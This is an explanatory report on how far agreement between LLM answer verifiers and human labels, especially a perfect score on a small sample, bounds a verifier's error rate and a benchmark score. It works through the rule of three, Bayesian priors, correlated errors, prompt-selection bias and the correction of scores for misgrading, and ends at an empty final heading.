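# Agreement between LLM answer verifiers and human judges: what a perfect result on a small sample shows

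## Answer verifiers and how they are checked against people

An answer verifier is a large language model (LLM) that marks another model's answer to a question as correct or incorrect. It is normally given a reference answer, which is the answer treated as correct. Researchers most often use verifiers to score benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for measuring what a model can do. They also use verifiers during training, to reward a model for correct answers. Either use can involve tens of thousands of answers. Before relying on a verifier, researchers usually ask people to label a small sample, from a few dozen answers to a few hundred, and count how often the verifier's verdicts match the labels. If nearly all of them match, the verifier grades the rest alone. How much this check shows depends on the size of the sample, the mix of answers in it and the quality of the human labels.

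### Why free-form answers need a grader

A short program can grade a multiple-choice benchmark by comparing letters, but a high score may partly reflect how the options are worded. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the right option without showing it the question. On TruthfulQA v2, which has two options per question, it picked correctly 83% of the time. Asking for a free-form answer avoids this problem, but the same correct answer can then be worded in many ways.

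If the reference answer is 1/2 and a model writes 0.5, a program that compares characters will reject it. Programmers therefore write rules that convert answers to a common form before comparing them. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, use such a rule for MATH, a set of competition problems. It treats three ways of typesetting one half as the same answer and accepts equal decimals when both sides are plain numbers, but counts a typeset 1/2 and 0.5 as different. Gulati and Wunder acknowledge that the rule may mislabel equivalent answers.

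One can patch that case, but there are always others, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". That example comes from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which tested three widely used sets of rules on mathematics problems. When the rules accepted an answer, it was correct more than 99% of the time, but they rejected about 14% of the correct answers.

A grader comparing two answers also needs the question, because an answer can have the right value and still be wrong. If the question is "write 0.5 as a fraction", the answer 0.5 is wrong. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) reports that when a problem asks for a simplified expression, LLM verifiers repeatedly accept unsimplified answers because they are equivalent to the correct one.

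### Graders with and without a reference answer

Exact rules are ordinary program code. They give the same verdict every time for the same answer, and anyone can inspect them, but they fail on forms of answer their programmers did not foresee.

An LLM that compares an answer with a reference answer is more flexible. Here, "answer verifier" normally means this kind of grader. Chandak and colleagues' prompt gives the model the question, the reference answer and the response, and instructs it to check only whether the two answers match, so it does not have to determine whether the reference is right.

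An LLM can also judge without a reference answer. Chandak and colleagues have a prompt that asks the model whether, to the best of its knowledge, the response is correct. The grader then has to know the answer or work it out, and in their tests this method agreed with human graders much less well than matching against a reference answer did. Papers often use "LLM judge" for both methods, so a reported agreement figure means little unless the reader knows whether the prompt contained a reference answer.

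Matching against a single reference answer works only if the question has a single correct answer, though its wording may vary. Two of the paper's authors reviewed 800 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, and kept only the 493 that both considered specific enough and uniquely answerable.

### One verification, step by step

Suppose the question is "A fair coin is tossed once. What is the probability of heads?" and the reference answer is 1/2. The response is several lines long, mentions that there are two outcomes and one favourable case, and ends with "so the probability is 0.5".

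Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, write the grader's task as a function of the question q, the response r and the reference answer a:

E(q, r, a) = ψ(ε(q, r), a)

Here ε extracts the final answer from the response, and ψ compares it with the reference, returning 1 if they are equivalent and 0 if not. In the coin example, ε has to return 0.5 and ignore the intermediate values 2 and 1. Extraction can be difficult when models reason at length, because they produce many intermediate results and sometimes revise their answers. A grader that extracts the wrong number can misjudge the response even if its comparison is accurate.

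An LLM verifier usually does both steps together, and its prompt can be very short. The prompt in *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark built from Korean university entrance exams, asks in one sentence whether the predicted answer matches the correct answer and tells the model to reply only "Correct" or "Incorrect". *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) uses a much more detailed prompt to have Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro grade answers to Olympiad problems. The prompt lists rules of equivalence, with 1/2 and 0.5 among the examples. The model must state the reference answer and then the answer it has extracted, try to prove that the two are the same, and only then give its verdict in a fixed format. For the coin question, that verdict would be "Correct", which a program records as 1.

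The prompt also defines what counts as "correct", and definitions differ. Chandak and colleagues allow a numerical answer to be off by up to 1%. They also allow a response to be more specific than the reference, but not vaguer, so they accept "Labrador" where the reference is "dog". Luong and colleagues require exactly the same value. If our model had answered 0.498, a verifier would be correct to accept it under the 1% rule and correct to reject it under the exact rule.

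Some responses contain no answer, often because the model reached its length limit. Luong and colleagues count these as incorrect. Liu and colleagues label them "invalid", a category that also covers faulty questions. Gulati and Wunder leave out responses that hit the length limit. For one of their models, Llama 3.1 8B, this gives an error rate of 49.4% on the MATH test problems, which would be 54.8% if the cut-off responses were counted as wrong. Human judges and the verifier have to follow the same convention, or they will disagree about responses that both have read correctly.

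### Comparing verdicts with human labels

To check a verifier, researchers draw a validation sample of answers and have people label each one correct or incorrect. People normally assign these human labels as the verifier does, by comparing each response with the reference answer. Labelling is slow. Chandak and colleagues, who used web search and calculators, spent about a minute on each MMLU-Pro response. At that pace, one person would need more than 330 hours to label 20,000 answers, but less than an hour to label 50.

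In careful studies, people label the answers blind, without seeing the verifier's verdict. Otherwise they may side with the verifier on doubtful cases, which would make agreement look better than it is. For *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people labelled 400 short answers blind. Every result in *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of medical questions, depends on one LLM's verdicts, and one author labelled 200 free-form answers blind.

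Each answer in the sample then falls into one of four cells. Luong and colleagues published such a table for 800 Olympiad solutions, some of them written by the same model that served as the verifier:

| | Human label: correct | Human label: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier: correct | 517 (match) | 1 (wrong acceptance) |
| Verifier: incorrect | 8 (wrong rejection) | 274 (match) |

A wrong acceptance is an incorrect answer that the verifier marks correct, also known as a false positive. A wrong rejection, or false negative, is a correct answer that the verifier marks incorrect. The usual measures all come from these four counts:

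| Measure | Definition | In this table |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | matches ÷ all answers | 791 ÷ 800 = 98.9% |
| Sensitivity | correct answers accepted ÷ all correct answers | 517 ÷ 525 = 98.5% |
| Specificity | incorrect answers rejected ÷ all incorrect answers | 274 ÷ 275 = 99.6% |
| Acceptance rate | answers accepted ÷ all answers | 518 ÷ 800 = 64.8% |

The acceptance rate is the model's reported score on a benchmark. Many papers give "recall" and "precision" instead of sensitivity and specificity. Recall is another name for sensitivity. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, here 517 out of 518. Unlike specificity, it depends partly on the share of all answers that are correct.

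Raw agreement doesn't show which way a verifier errs. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, the verifier and the human raters agreed on 88.3% of answers. The verifier wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%, so its sensitivity was 85% and its specificity almost 97%. It was stricter than the human raters, for instance towards answers that were factually correct but incomplete.

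Raw agreement also looks impressive when most answers are of one kind. Chandak and colleagues point out that if a model gets 70% of the questions right, a "verifier" that accepts everything will agree with people 70% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement one would expect by chance, given how often each side says "correct". A kappa of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance. In the Olympiad table, people marked 65.6% of the solutions correct and the verifier 64.8%. By chance both would say "correct" for 0.656 × 0.648 of the answers and both "incorrect" for 0.344 × 0.352, which adds up to about 0.546. Kappa is then (0.989 − 0.546) / (1 − 0.546), or about 0.98. For the verifier that accepts everything, p_o and p_e are both 0.70, and kappa is 0.

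Chandak and colleagues prefer Scott's pi, a similar measure that calculates p_e from the average of the two acceptance rates. They object that, for the same raw agreement, kappa goes up as the verifier's acceptance rate moves away from the human one, when it should go down. The difference between the two measures can be tiny. On the legal data, where the acceptance rates are ten points apart, kappa is 0.738 and pi is 0.735.

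### Fifty matches out of fifty

The rest of this report uses one invented example. A verifier grades 20,000 answers and accepts 80% of them. Researchers draw 50 at random, and people label them blind. They label 40 correct and 10 incorrect, and the verifier's verdict matches the human label on all 50. Raw agreement, sensitivity and specificity are all 100%, and kappa is 1.

Some published checks use samples of about this size. *VeriWeb* (2025), a benchmark of web research tasks, compares its LLM grader with human judgments on 50 responses, though this grader scores responses from 0 to 10. For *D3-Gym* (2026), a collection of data-analysis tasks, one author labelled 52 outputs. The verifier matched 48 of the labels, with a kappa of 0.85, and in all four disagreements it rejected a correct output. *D3-Gym* concludes that the verifier may discard a few valid tasks but "does not allow low-quality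 outputs" into the collection. The reported figures imply that only about twenty outputs in the sample were incorrect, which seems weak support for such an unqualified claim.

People usually conclude from a result like fifty out of fifty that the verifier is reliable enough to grade all 20,000 answers. This conclusion combines several claims, and the fifty labels support some of them better than others.

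The claim is that the error rate is low, but the sample can only show that no errors turned up in it. How low the rate needs to be depends on the use. An error rate of 1% would mean 200 wrong verdicts among the 20,000, which may be harmless in a rough comparison of two models but serious if someone plans to use the accepted answers as training data.

The verifier also needs low rates of both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. Only the 10 incorrect answers test for wrong acceptances, because a verifier cannot wrongly accept a correct answer. The other 40 test only for wrong rejections. A score of 50 out of 50 therefore combines two smaller results, with all 40 correct answers accepted and all 10 incorrect answers rejected.

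Because the researchers drew the sample at random from the 20,000 answers, they can use probability theory to draw conclusions about the whole set. They can't do the same for answers that a new model will produce next month, or for answers in another language. Even within the 20,000, a sample of 50 will probably include no examples of an unusual kind of answer that makes up one in 200 of the total, or 100 answers.

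Finally, "error" here means disagreement with a human label, so the claim holds only if those labels are right. The people and the verifier worked from the same reference answers. If the reference answer is 1/3 but the correct answer is 1/2, a careful human judge and the verifier will both mark 0.5 incorrect, and the table will count that as a match.

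## What zero disagreements in a sample says about the error rate

All 50 verdicts in the running example matched the human labels, so the error rate in the sample is zero, but the rate among all 20,000 answers is probably higher. A verifier with a 1% error rate will often grade 50 answers without a mistake. This almost never happens with a 20% error rate, so the sample does provide an upper bound on the error rate.

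### The upper limit after a perfect sample

Suppose the verifier's verdict differs from the human label on a share e of all the answers. An answer drawn at random then gives a match with probability 1 − e. If the answers are independent, the probability that n of them all match is

(1 − e)^n

If the error rate were 10%, the probability of 50 matches out of 50 would be 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so this result is good evidence that the rate is below 10%. If the error rate were 1%, the probability would be 61%, so the sample does not rule out a rate of 1%.

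The cut-off between "excluded" and "still possible" is a convention. Here, the upper limit is the error rate at which a perfect sample has a probability of 5%. Solving (1 − e)^n = 0.05 for e gives

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 50 this is 5.8%, or about 1,160 wrong verdicts among the 20,000. If the true rate were any higher, a perfect sample would turn up less than one time in twenty. (Strictly, drawing 50 different answers from a finite set makes the draws slightly dependent, but with 20,000 answers the effect is too small to matter.)

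The upper limit is about 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small e the logarithm of 1 − e is close to −e, so the equation becomes ne ≈ 3. In *The First Positive*, Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000) describe the rule as a good match for the exact calculation in samples of more than 30, where the two differ by less than half a percentage point.

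| Sample size, no disagreements | Exact upper limit | Rule of three | Wrong verdicts this allows among 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | about 2,780 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% | about 1,160 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | about 590 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% | about 200 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% | about 60 |

The upper limit on the error rate is inversely proportional to the sample size. To lower it from 5.8% to about 1%, researchers need six times as many labels, still with no disagreements.

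The rule comes up most often in medicine, where Hanley and Lippman-Hand wrote about it in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) returns to one of their examples. An established contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue show up on scans, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report on a new agent describes 167 patients without a single reaction. That result is still compatible with a risk of 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the risk with the old agent. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gave the same reminder to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths in their series of endoscopic operations.

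Papers on AI systems sometimes report an upper limit on the failure rate along with a perfect score. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a system that turns written descriptions into a formal engineering language and revises its output until a checker finds no errors. The system succeeded in all 604 test cases. The paper gives an exact upper limit of about 0.5% on the failure rate and adds that this limit applies only to cases drawn from the same mixture of prompts and models.

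Statistical software often gives 7.1% as the limit for a sample of 50 because it calculates a two-sided interval. A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% for a true rate above it and 2.5% for one below it, so its upper end is 1 − 0.025^(1/50), or 7.1%. But an error rate can't be below zero, so after a perfect sample the lower 2.5% goes unused. As GraphPad's *The meaning of "95% confidence" when the numerator is zero* points out, the "95%" interval really gives 97.5% confidence. Either figure is fine as long as the paper specifies which one it is.

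### How often a flawed verifier gets a perfect score

One can also start from a verifier with a known error rate and ask how often it would pass the check.

| True error rate | Chance of a perfect sample of 50 | Chance of a perfect sample of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 78% | 22% |
| 1% | 61% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 36% | 0.2% |
| 3% | 22% | below 0.1% |
| 5% | 8% | below 0.1% |
| 10% | 0.5% | below 0.1% |

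A verifier that is wrong on 2% of answers would make about 400 mistakes among the 20,000. It would still have about a 36% chance of making no mistakes in a sample of 50, so a research team could honestly report complete agreement with human judges on that sample.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to safety tests, in which testers send a model adversarial prompts and count the harmful replies. If a model responds harmfully to 1% of prompts, a test needs at least 299 prompts to bring the chance of seeing no harmful replies below 5%.

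Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should move someone's opinion between two error rates, by dividing the probability of a clean result at the higher rate by its probability at the lower rate. For a verifier with no disagreements in 50 answers, comparing 10% with 1% gives 0.5% ÷ 61%, or less than a hundredth. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should now be almost certain that 10% is wrong. Comparing 2% with 1% gives 36% ÷ 61%, or about 0.6, so someone who had thought those two rates equally likely should now give the 1% rate a probability of only 62%.

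Zero disagreements in a sample of 50 is strong evidence that a verifier isn't bad, but very weak evidence that it is excellent rather than good. Telling two error rates apart takes more trials as the rates get smaller. By Kaur's figures, it takes 138 trials without a disagreement to halve the odds of a 1% error rate relative to a 0.5% rate, and 458 to cut them to a tenth.

### Why the textbook error bar disappears

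Many papers put error bars on a percentage with a formula from introductory statistics, which relies on the central limit theorem:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the error rate in the sample. If p is 0, the square root is also 0, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Taken literally, this interval would prove that the verifier never errs, whether the sample had 50 labels or three.

The formula estimates uncertainty from the variation within the sample, and a sample of identical results has none. The formula is still unreliable when there is a single mismatch. With one mismatch in 50, the estimated error rate is 2% and the interval runs from −1.9% to 5.9%, even though an error rate can't be negative. The exact one-sided upper limit for one mismatch in 50 is 9.1%.

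Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show both faults on a real 20-question test of tool use, where some intervals have zero width and others extend below 0% or above 100%. They also simulated many small benchmarks with known true accuracies to measure how often each type of interval contained the true value. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time.

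Bootstrapping also did badly. It means drawing new samples from the observed one, with repetition, and measuring how much the results vary. It can't help after a perfect check, because every new sample drawn from 50 matches consists of 50 matches.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which calculates the variation expected at each candidate error rate instead of estimating it from the sample. They consider the exact interval generally somewhat too wide. For a perfect sample of 50, the choice makes no practical difference. The two-sided exact and Wilson intervals both end at 7.1%, and the Bayesian interval ends at 7.0%.

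### How probable each error rate is

The method that gives a 95% limit of 5.8% will produce a limit above the true error rate in at least 95% of samples. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the error rate is below 5.8%. To calculate that probability, researchers also need a prior, which is a statement of how plausible each error rate was before the check.

The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every error rate between 0% and 100% as equally plausible. Bayes' rule multiplies the plausibility of each rate by the probability that it would have produced the data, which is (1 − e)^50. Rates near zero keep most of their weight and high rates lose nearly all of theirs. The result is a distribution called Beta(1, n + 1), and its mean is

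1 / (n + 2)

Starting from a uniform prior, the expected error rate after 50 matches out of 50 is 1/52, or 1.9%. This is also the probability that the verifier gets the next randomly drawn answer wrong. At that rate, it would give about 385 wrong verdicts in 20,000. There is a 95% probability that the error rate is below 5.7%, which is close to the exact 95% upper confidence limit. The probability that it is below 1% is only 40%, so the error rate is more likely than not to be above 1%.

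The uniform prior gives a 50% probability to error rates above 50%, which hardly anyone would believe about a capable language model comparing short answers with a reference. Winkler and colleagues object to supposedly neutral priors for this reason, and also because there are several of them and they give very different results when the count is zero. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%. After 50 matches, it gives a mean of 1.0% and a 95% limit of 3.8%, which is a third lower than the limit the uniform prior gives for the same labels.

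Winkler and colleagues prefer a prior that reflects what people already know. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior has about the same weight as having already seen *a* errors in *a* + *b* answers. For a verifier, the obvious source is its record on similar material, but such records vary a lot. In the studies described earlier, the Olympiad verifier disagreed with people on 1.1% of solutions and the legal verifier on 11.7% of answers. The last two priors below are invented, but they cover roughly that range.

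| Prior | Mean before the check | Mean after 50 matches | 95% limit after 50 matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 1.0% | 3.8% |
| Good record, Beta(1, 49) | 2% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Poor record, Beta(5, 45) | 10% | 5.0% | 9.0% |

A justified prior can therefore raise or lower the upper limit on the error rate. If similar verifiers have done well on similar answers, 50 more matches support a limit of about 3%. If they have tended to disagree with human judges on a tenth of answers, the perfect sample is partly luck, and 5% is a better guess for the error rate than zero.

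The risk is that the result depends entirely on the prior. For the contrast agent, Winkler and colleagues chose a prior centred on the old agent's risk. After the 167 patients, their 95% upper limit was 0.11%, against 1.8% from the rule of three. Most of that difference comes from assuming that the new agent resembles the old one. A paper that uses this method for a verifier should explain where the prior came from and report the rule-of-three limit as well.

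The paper also warns against using an upper limit as an estimate. One author's newborn daughter was the first to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The probability that she was ill depended on the test's false positive rate. The rule of three puts that rate at no more than 3/13,000, and using this limit in Bayes' rule gives a 1.8% probability of illness. The paper's best estimate of the rate, which combines the record with expert opinion, gives 5.3%, so the seemingly cautious figure understated the danger. Similarly, 5.8% is the right upper limit for the verifier's error rate but a poor estimate of it.

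### Several answers to the same question

The formula (1 − e)^n holds only if the answers are independent. Researchers often have a model answer each question several times, so the 20,000 answers might be eight attempts at each of 2,500 questions. If they draw 50 answers at random, they will seldom get two attempts at the same question, and the 5.8% limit still applies. Labelling is faster if a person reads a question once and then marks all eight attempts, but the 48 labels from six questions may not be independent, so the formula may not hold.

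A verifier tends to repeat its mistakes, so its labels on several attempts at the same question are not independent. Suppose a model attempts each question eight times, and the reference answer to one question is an interval. If the verifier fails to recognise the same interval written as an inequality, it will reject every attempt written that way, and a model that writes an inequality once will probably do so on most of its attempts. On a question whose answer is a single integer, the verifier will probably judge all eight attempts correctly. In both cases, the last seven labels add little to what the first shows about the verifier's error rate.

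Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between errors on the same question. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If ρ is 0, all 48 answers count in full. If ρ is 1, the verifier is right or wrong on whole questions at a time, and the 48 answers count as six.

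Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, had Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, answer almost 25,000 mathematics questions eight times each. The estimated correlation between verifier errors on attempts at the same question was 0.530, with a 95% interval from 0.500 to 0.560. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors in training, cites this estimate. The design effect is then 1 + 7 × 0.53 = 4.71, so eight attempts count as 1.70 independent ones.

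By the same calculation, the 48 labelled answers count as about 10 independent ones. A perfect sample of 10 gives an upper limit of roughly 25% on the error rate, compared with about 6% for 48 independent answers. This is approximate because the design effect describes how clustering widens the spread of an average, and a perfect sample is an extreme case. Bowyer and colleagues instead give each question its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution. Applying that model to the verifier's errors, with a correlation of 0.53, gives a limit of about 18% for six questions without an error, which is still three times the 6% limit for independent answers.

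The 0.53 may not carry over to an LLM verifier. Xin studied four sets of exact rules, which fail on particular formats, whereas a language model may fail less predictably. Questions also differ in difficulty, which can produce a correlation even if the errors on any one question are independent. Xin acknowledges this and does not try to separate the two effects. The calculation also uses the rules' verdicts and the reference answers but no human labels, so it is unclear how it separates wrong verdicts from wrong answers. If it does not, part of the 0.53 comes from the model getting some questions right every time and others wrong every time.

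The correlation depends heavily on the type of answer. In Xin's data it was close to zero for answers with units or percent signs, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. For large numbers, the estimate was 0.0 after 29 questions and 0.66 after 243, so an estimate from a small pilot study can be badly wrong. Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the 48 answers equivalent to 28 independent ones and raises the upper limit on the error rate to 10%.

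A sample with no errors can't show whether errors cluster. The standard correction for clustered data doesn't help, because it sums products of deviations from the average, and in a perfect sample every deviation is zero. Researchers have to estimate the correlation between errors from other data or avoid the issue by labelling one answer per question. The perfect score on 604 engineering cases may have this weakness too. The 0.5% limit treats all 604 cases as independent, but each case pairs a prompt with one of four models, so many presumably share a prompt.

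### Choosing the verifier on its own validation sample

The reasoning so far applies to a verifier that was fixed before anyone looked at the labels. But researchers often try several prompts on the labelled answers and keep the one that agrees best with the labels. Its score is then partly a result of that selection.

Suppose they write five prompts, each of which errs on 3% of answers. Any one of them has a 22% chance of a perfect sample of 50. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is

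1 − (1 − 0.22)^5 ≈ 71%

The researchers will probably be able to report agreement on 50 out of 50 answers, but the prompt they pick will be no better than the other four. With that prompt, the verifier will still misjudge about 600 of the 20,000 answers.

The 71% chance that at least one of the five prompts gets a perfect score rests on an unfavourable assumption, that their errors are independent. Five prompts for the same language model will mostly produce errors on the same answers, and if their errors coincided completely, the chance would stay at 22%. For any real set of prompts, it is somewhere between the two figures. Trying different language models as well as different prompts probably brings it closer to 71%.

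If the researchers chose the five prompts before looking at any results, they can correct for picking among them by dividing the 5% by five. The limit becomes 1 − 0.01^(1/50), or 8.8%, and it holds for whichever prompt they pick. The correction works even if the prompts' errors overlap, although the limit is then higher than necessary. It requires counting everything the researchers tried, including prompts they dropped early. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), which deals with AI agents that reuse the same benchmark to choose between changes to themselves, divides the permitted error similarly. Its bound combines exact one-sided limits, each calculated at a quarter of the error level.

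No simple division works when researchers revise a prompt in response to its mistakes. Suppose the first version disagrees with the human labels on two of the 50 answers, which puts the upper limit at 12.1%. The researchers read the two answers, add a rule to the prompt for each, run it again and get 50 out of 50. The formula for a perfect sample would now give 5.8%, but the researchers wrote the rules to produce the two new matches. The rules may help with similar answers elsewhere in the 20,000, or they may make the verifier too lenient with answers that aren't in the sample, and the researchers can't tell which from the same 50 labels.

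Choosing a different verifier for each type of answer creates the same problem on a larger scale. Xin had people label 5,556 answers, compared five verifiers on each type of answer, and sent each type to the verifier that had been most accurate on it. The combination was right on 97.1% of the answers it covered, but Xin measured this with the same labels used to choose the verifiers. Xin acknowledges this and recommends repeating the test on answers not used to choose them.

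The same remedy works for prompts. The researchers can use the first 50 labels however they like, then keep the prompt, the model and its settings unchanged and draw a new sample of 50. If the verifier matches all the new labels, the 5.8% limit applies without correction. The prompt that won among the five above, which has a true error rate of 3%, would have a 22% chance of matching all 50 new labels.

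## Wrong acceptances, wrong rejections and the error in a benchmark score

The 5.8% limit on the verifier's error rate covers wrong acceptances and wrong rejections together. There is less evidence about each kind of error alone, because only part of the sample tests for it. Wrong acceptances raise a benchmark score, while wrong rejections lower it.

### Separate limits for the two kinds of error

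The formula for a perfect sample works for each group of answers separately:

| Error | Answers that test for it | Errors found | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejection | 40 correct | 0 | 7.2% of correct answers |
| Wrong acceptance | 10 incorrect | 0 | 25.9% of incorrect answers |

The verifier's specificity could be as low as 74%, even though it was 100% in the sample. A verifier that accepts one in ten incorrect answers has a 35% chance of rejecting all ten incorrect answers in the sample, and one that accepts one in five has an 11% chance.

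Each limit has 95% confidence on its own. For 95% confidence that both hold, researchers can allow each a 2.5% chance of failure, which raises the limits to 8.8% and 30.8%.

Wrong acceptances become harder to test for as models improve. If a model answers 95% of questions correctly, a random sample of 50 will contain two or three incorrect answers on average. Even if the verifier rejects all three, the upper limit on its rate of wrong acceptances is 63%. About 8% of such samples will contain no incorrect answers and so give no information about specificity.

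### A kappa of 1 adds no assurance

After a perfect sample, the correction for chance in Cohen's kappa has no effect. Raw agreement p_o is 1, so

κ = (1 − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = 1

whatever the chance agreement p_e is. In the running example p_e is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, but it cancels out.

Kappa would also be 1 if the sample had 49 correct answers and one incorrect answer, and the verifier agreed with the human judges on all 50. A single incorrect answer barely tests specificity, because the upper limit on the rate of wrong acceptances is then 95%. If the verifier had accepted that answer, raw agreement would have been 98% but kappa would have been 0, as it is for any verifier that accepts every answer.

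If people label all 50 answers as correct and the verifier accepts them all, p_e is 1 and kappa is 0/0, which is undefined. An undefined kappa can therefore show that a sample contains only one kind of answer, but the two class counts show this too, and they also give the limits above.

### How errors change the score

Let θ be the model's true accuracy, meaning the share of its answers that are correct. The verifier accepts some answers from each group. Out of all answers, a share θ are correct, and it accepts a fraction of them equal to its sensitivity. A share 1 − θ are incorrect, and it accepts a fraction of these equal to 1 minus its specificity. The acceptance rate p is the sum:

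p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Suppose a verifier with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 90% grades a model with a true accuracy of 80%. It rightly accepts 78.4% of all answers and wrongly accepts 2%, so the model's measured score is 80.4%. The verifier misjudges 3.6% of the answers, or 720 out of 20,000, but the score is off by only 0.4 points because the wrong rejections (1.6%) offset most of the wrong acceptances.

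*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) uses an LLM judge to check whether recommended items exist in a catalogue, and the judge's errors also partly cancelled. It made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other, which shifted the measured rate by only 4 percentage points. That shift can be acceptable when estimating a rate, but training data built from the individual verdicts would still contain all 24 errors.

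The cancellation also depends on the model's accuracy. The same verifier would report 54% for a model that is right 50% of the time, and 93.6% for one that is right 95% of the time. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) give the accuracy at which the two errors balance:

(1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

For this verifier it is 0.10/0.12, or 83%. The verifier flatters models below that accuracy and marks down models above it.

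If the error rates are known, one can solve the acceptance-rate equation for θ:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Applied to the example, the correction gives (0.804 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.704/0.88 = 80%, the true accuracy. The denominator measures how well the verifier separates correct from incorrect answers. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts both kinds equally often. When it is 0, the correction cannot be calculated.

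A small denominator also magnifies any mistake in the estimated error rates, and those estimates may be poor. In the recommender study, the specificity for one catalogue was based on three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

The correction can also fail with plenty of labels if they come from different material. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) estimated its judges' error rates on a full test set and applied them to easier subsets. Of 35 corrected accuracies, 30 were above 100%, including 28 whose whole confidence interval was above 100%. More labels from the full set would not have fixed this, because the judges made fewer errors on the easier subsets.

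### Correcting the score after a perfect sample

In the running example, the estimated sensitivity and specificity are both 1, so the corrected score is (0.80 + 1 − 1) / (1 + 1 − 1) = 0.80, the same as the raw score. This is a reasonable best estimate, but its error bar is a problem.

Lee and colleagues derive the variance of the corrected score. With n answers graded automatically, and m₁ correct and m₀ incorrect answers in the validation sample, it is approximately

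[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/m₁ ] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

The first term reflects which questions happened to be on the benchmark, and it shrinks as the verifier grades more answers. The second term comes from estimating specificity on m₀ incorrect answers. Its weight is (1 − θ)² because an error in that estimate affects only the incorrect answers, whose share is 1 − θ. The third term comes from estimating sensitivity and has weight θ² for the equivalent reason. The denominator makes all three terms larger when the verifier separates correct and incorrect answers poorly.

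After a perfect sample, specificity(1 − specificity) and sensitivity(1 − sensitivity) are both 1 × 0, so the second and third terms are zero. This leaves only the textbook error bar on the score, which gives 80% ± 0.6 points for 20,000 answers. Using the formula after 50 labels therefore amounts to assuming that the verifier is flawless, for the same reason that the textbook interval for the error rate has zero width.

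*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models reason about documents in which invented names and numbers replace the real ones. A program first accepts exact matches, and an LLM verifier then checks the remaining answers. On 200 randomly chosen examples, the verifier agreed with a human annotator every time. Applying the correction therefore left the score unchanged, and Tighidet and colleagues conclude that "no correction is needed in our case". Their interval for the score has no term for the uncertainty from the human-labelled sample.

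They warn that perfect agreement does not mean there is no uncertainty, and they give a lower bound of 98.2% for both sensitivity and specificity. But that would require 200 correct answers and 200 incorrect ones. Their 200 examples include both kinds, so one kind must have 100 examples or fewer, and the same two-sided calculation gives a lower bound of at most 96.4% for that kind.

Lee and colleagues avoid the vanishing terms by adding one imaginary match and one imaginary mismatch to each group before calculating the interval. They adjust the acceptance rate similarly, which hardly matters for 20,000 answers, and shift the centre of the interval slightly. For the running example, the inputs become:

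| Quantity | Based on | Plain estimate | Adjusted estimate | Share of the adjusted variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 20,000 verdicts | 80% | 80% | 1.3% |
| Specificity | 10 incorrect answers | 100% | 11/12 = 91.7% | 40.5% |
| Sensitivity | 40 correct answers | 100% | 41/42 = 97.6% | 58.2% |

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 50 human labels. Sensitivity contributes more than specificity, even though it is estimated from a larger group, because it affects 80% of the answers.

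### What an 80% score can mean

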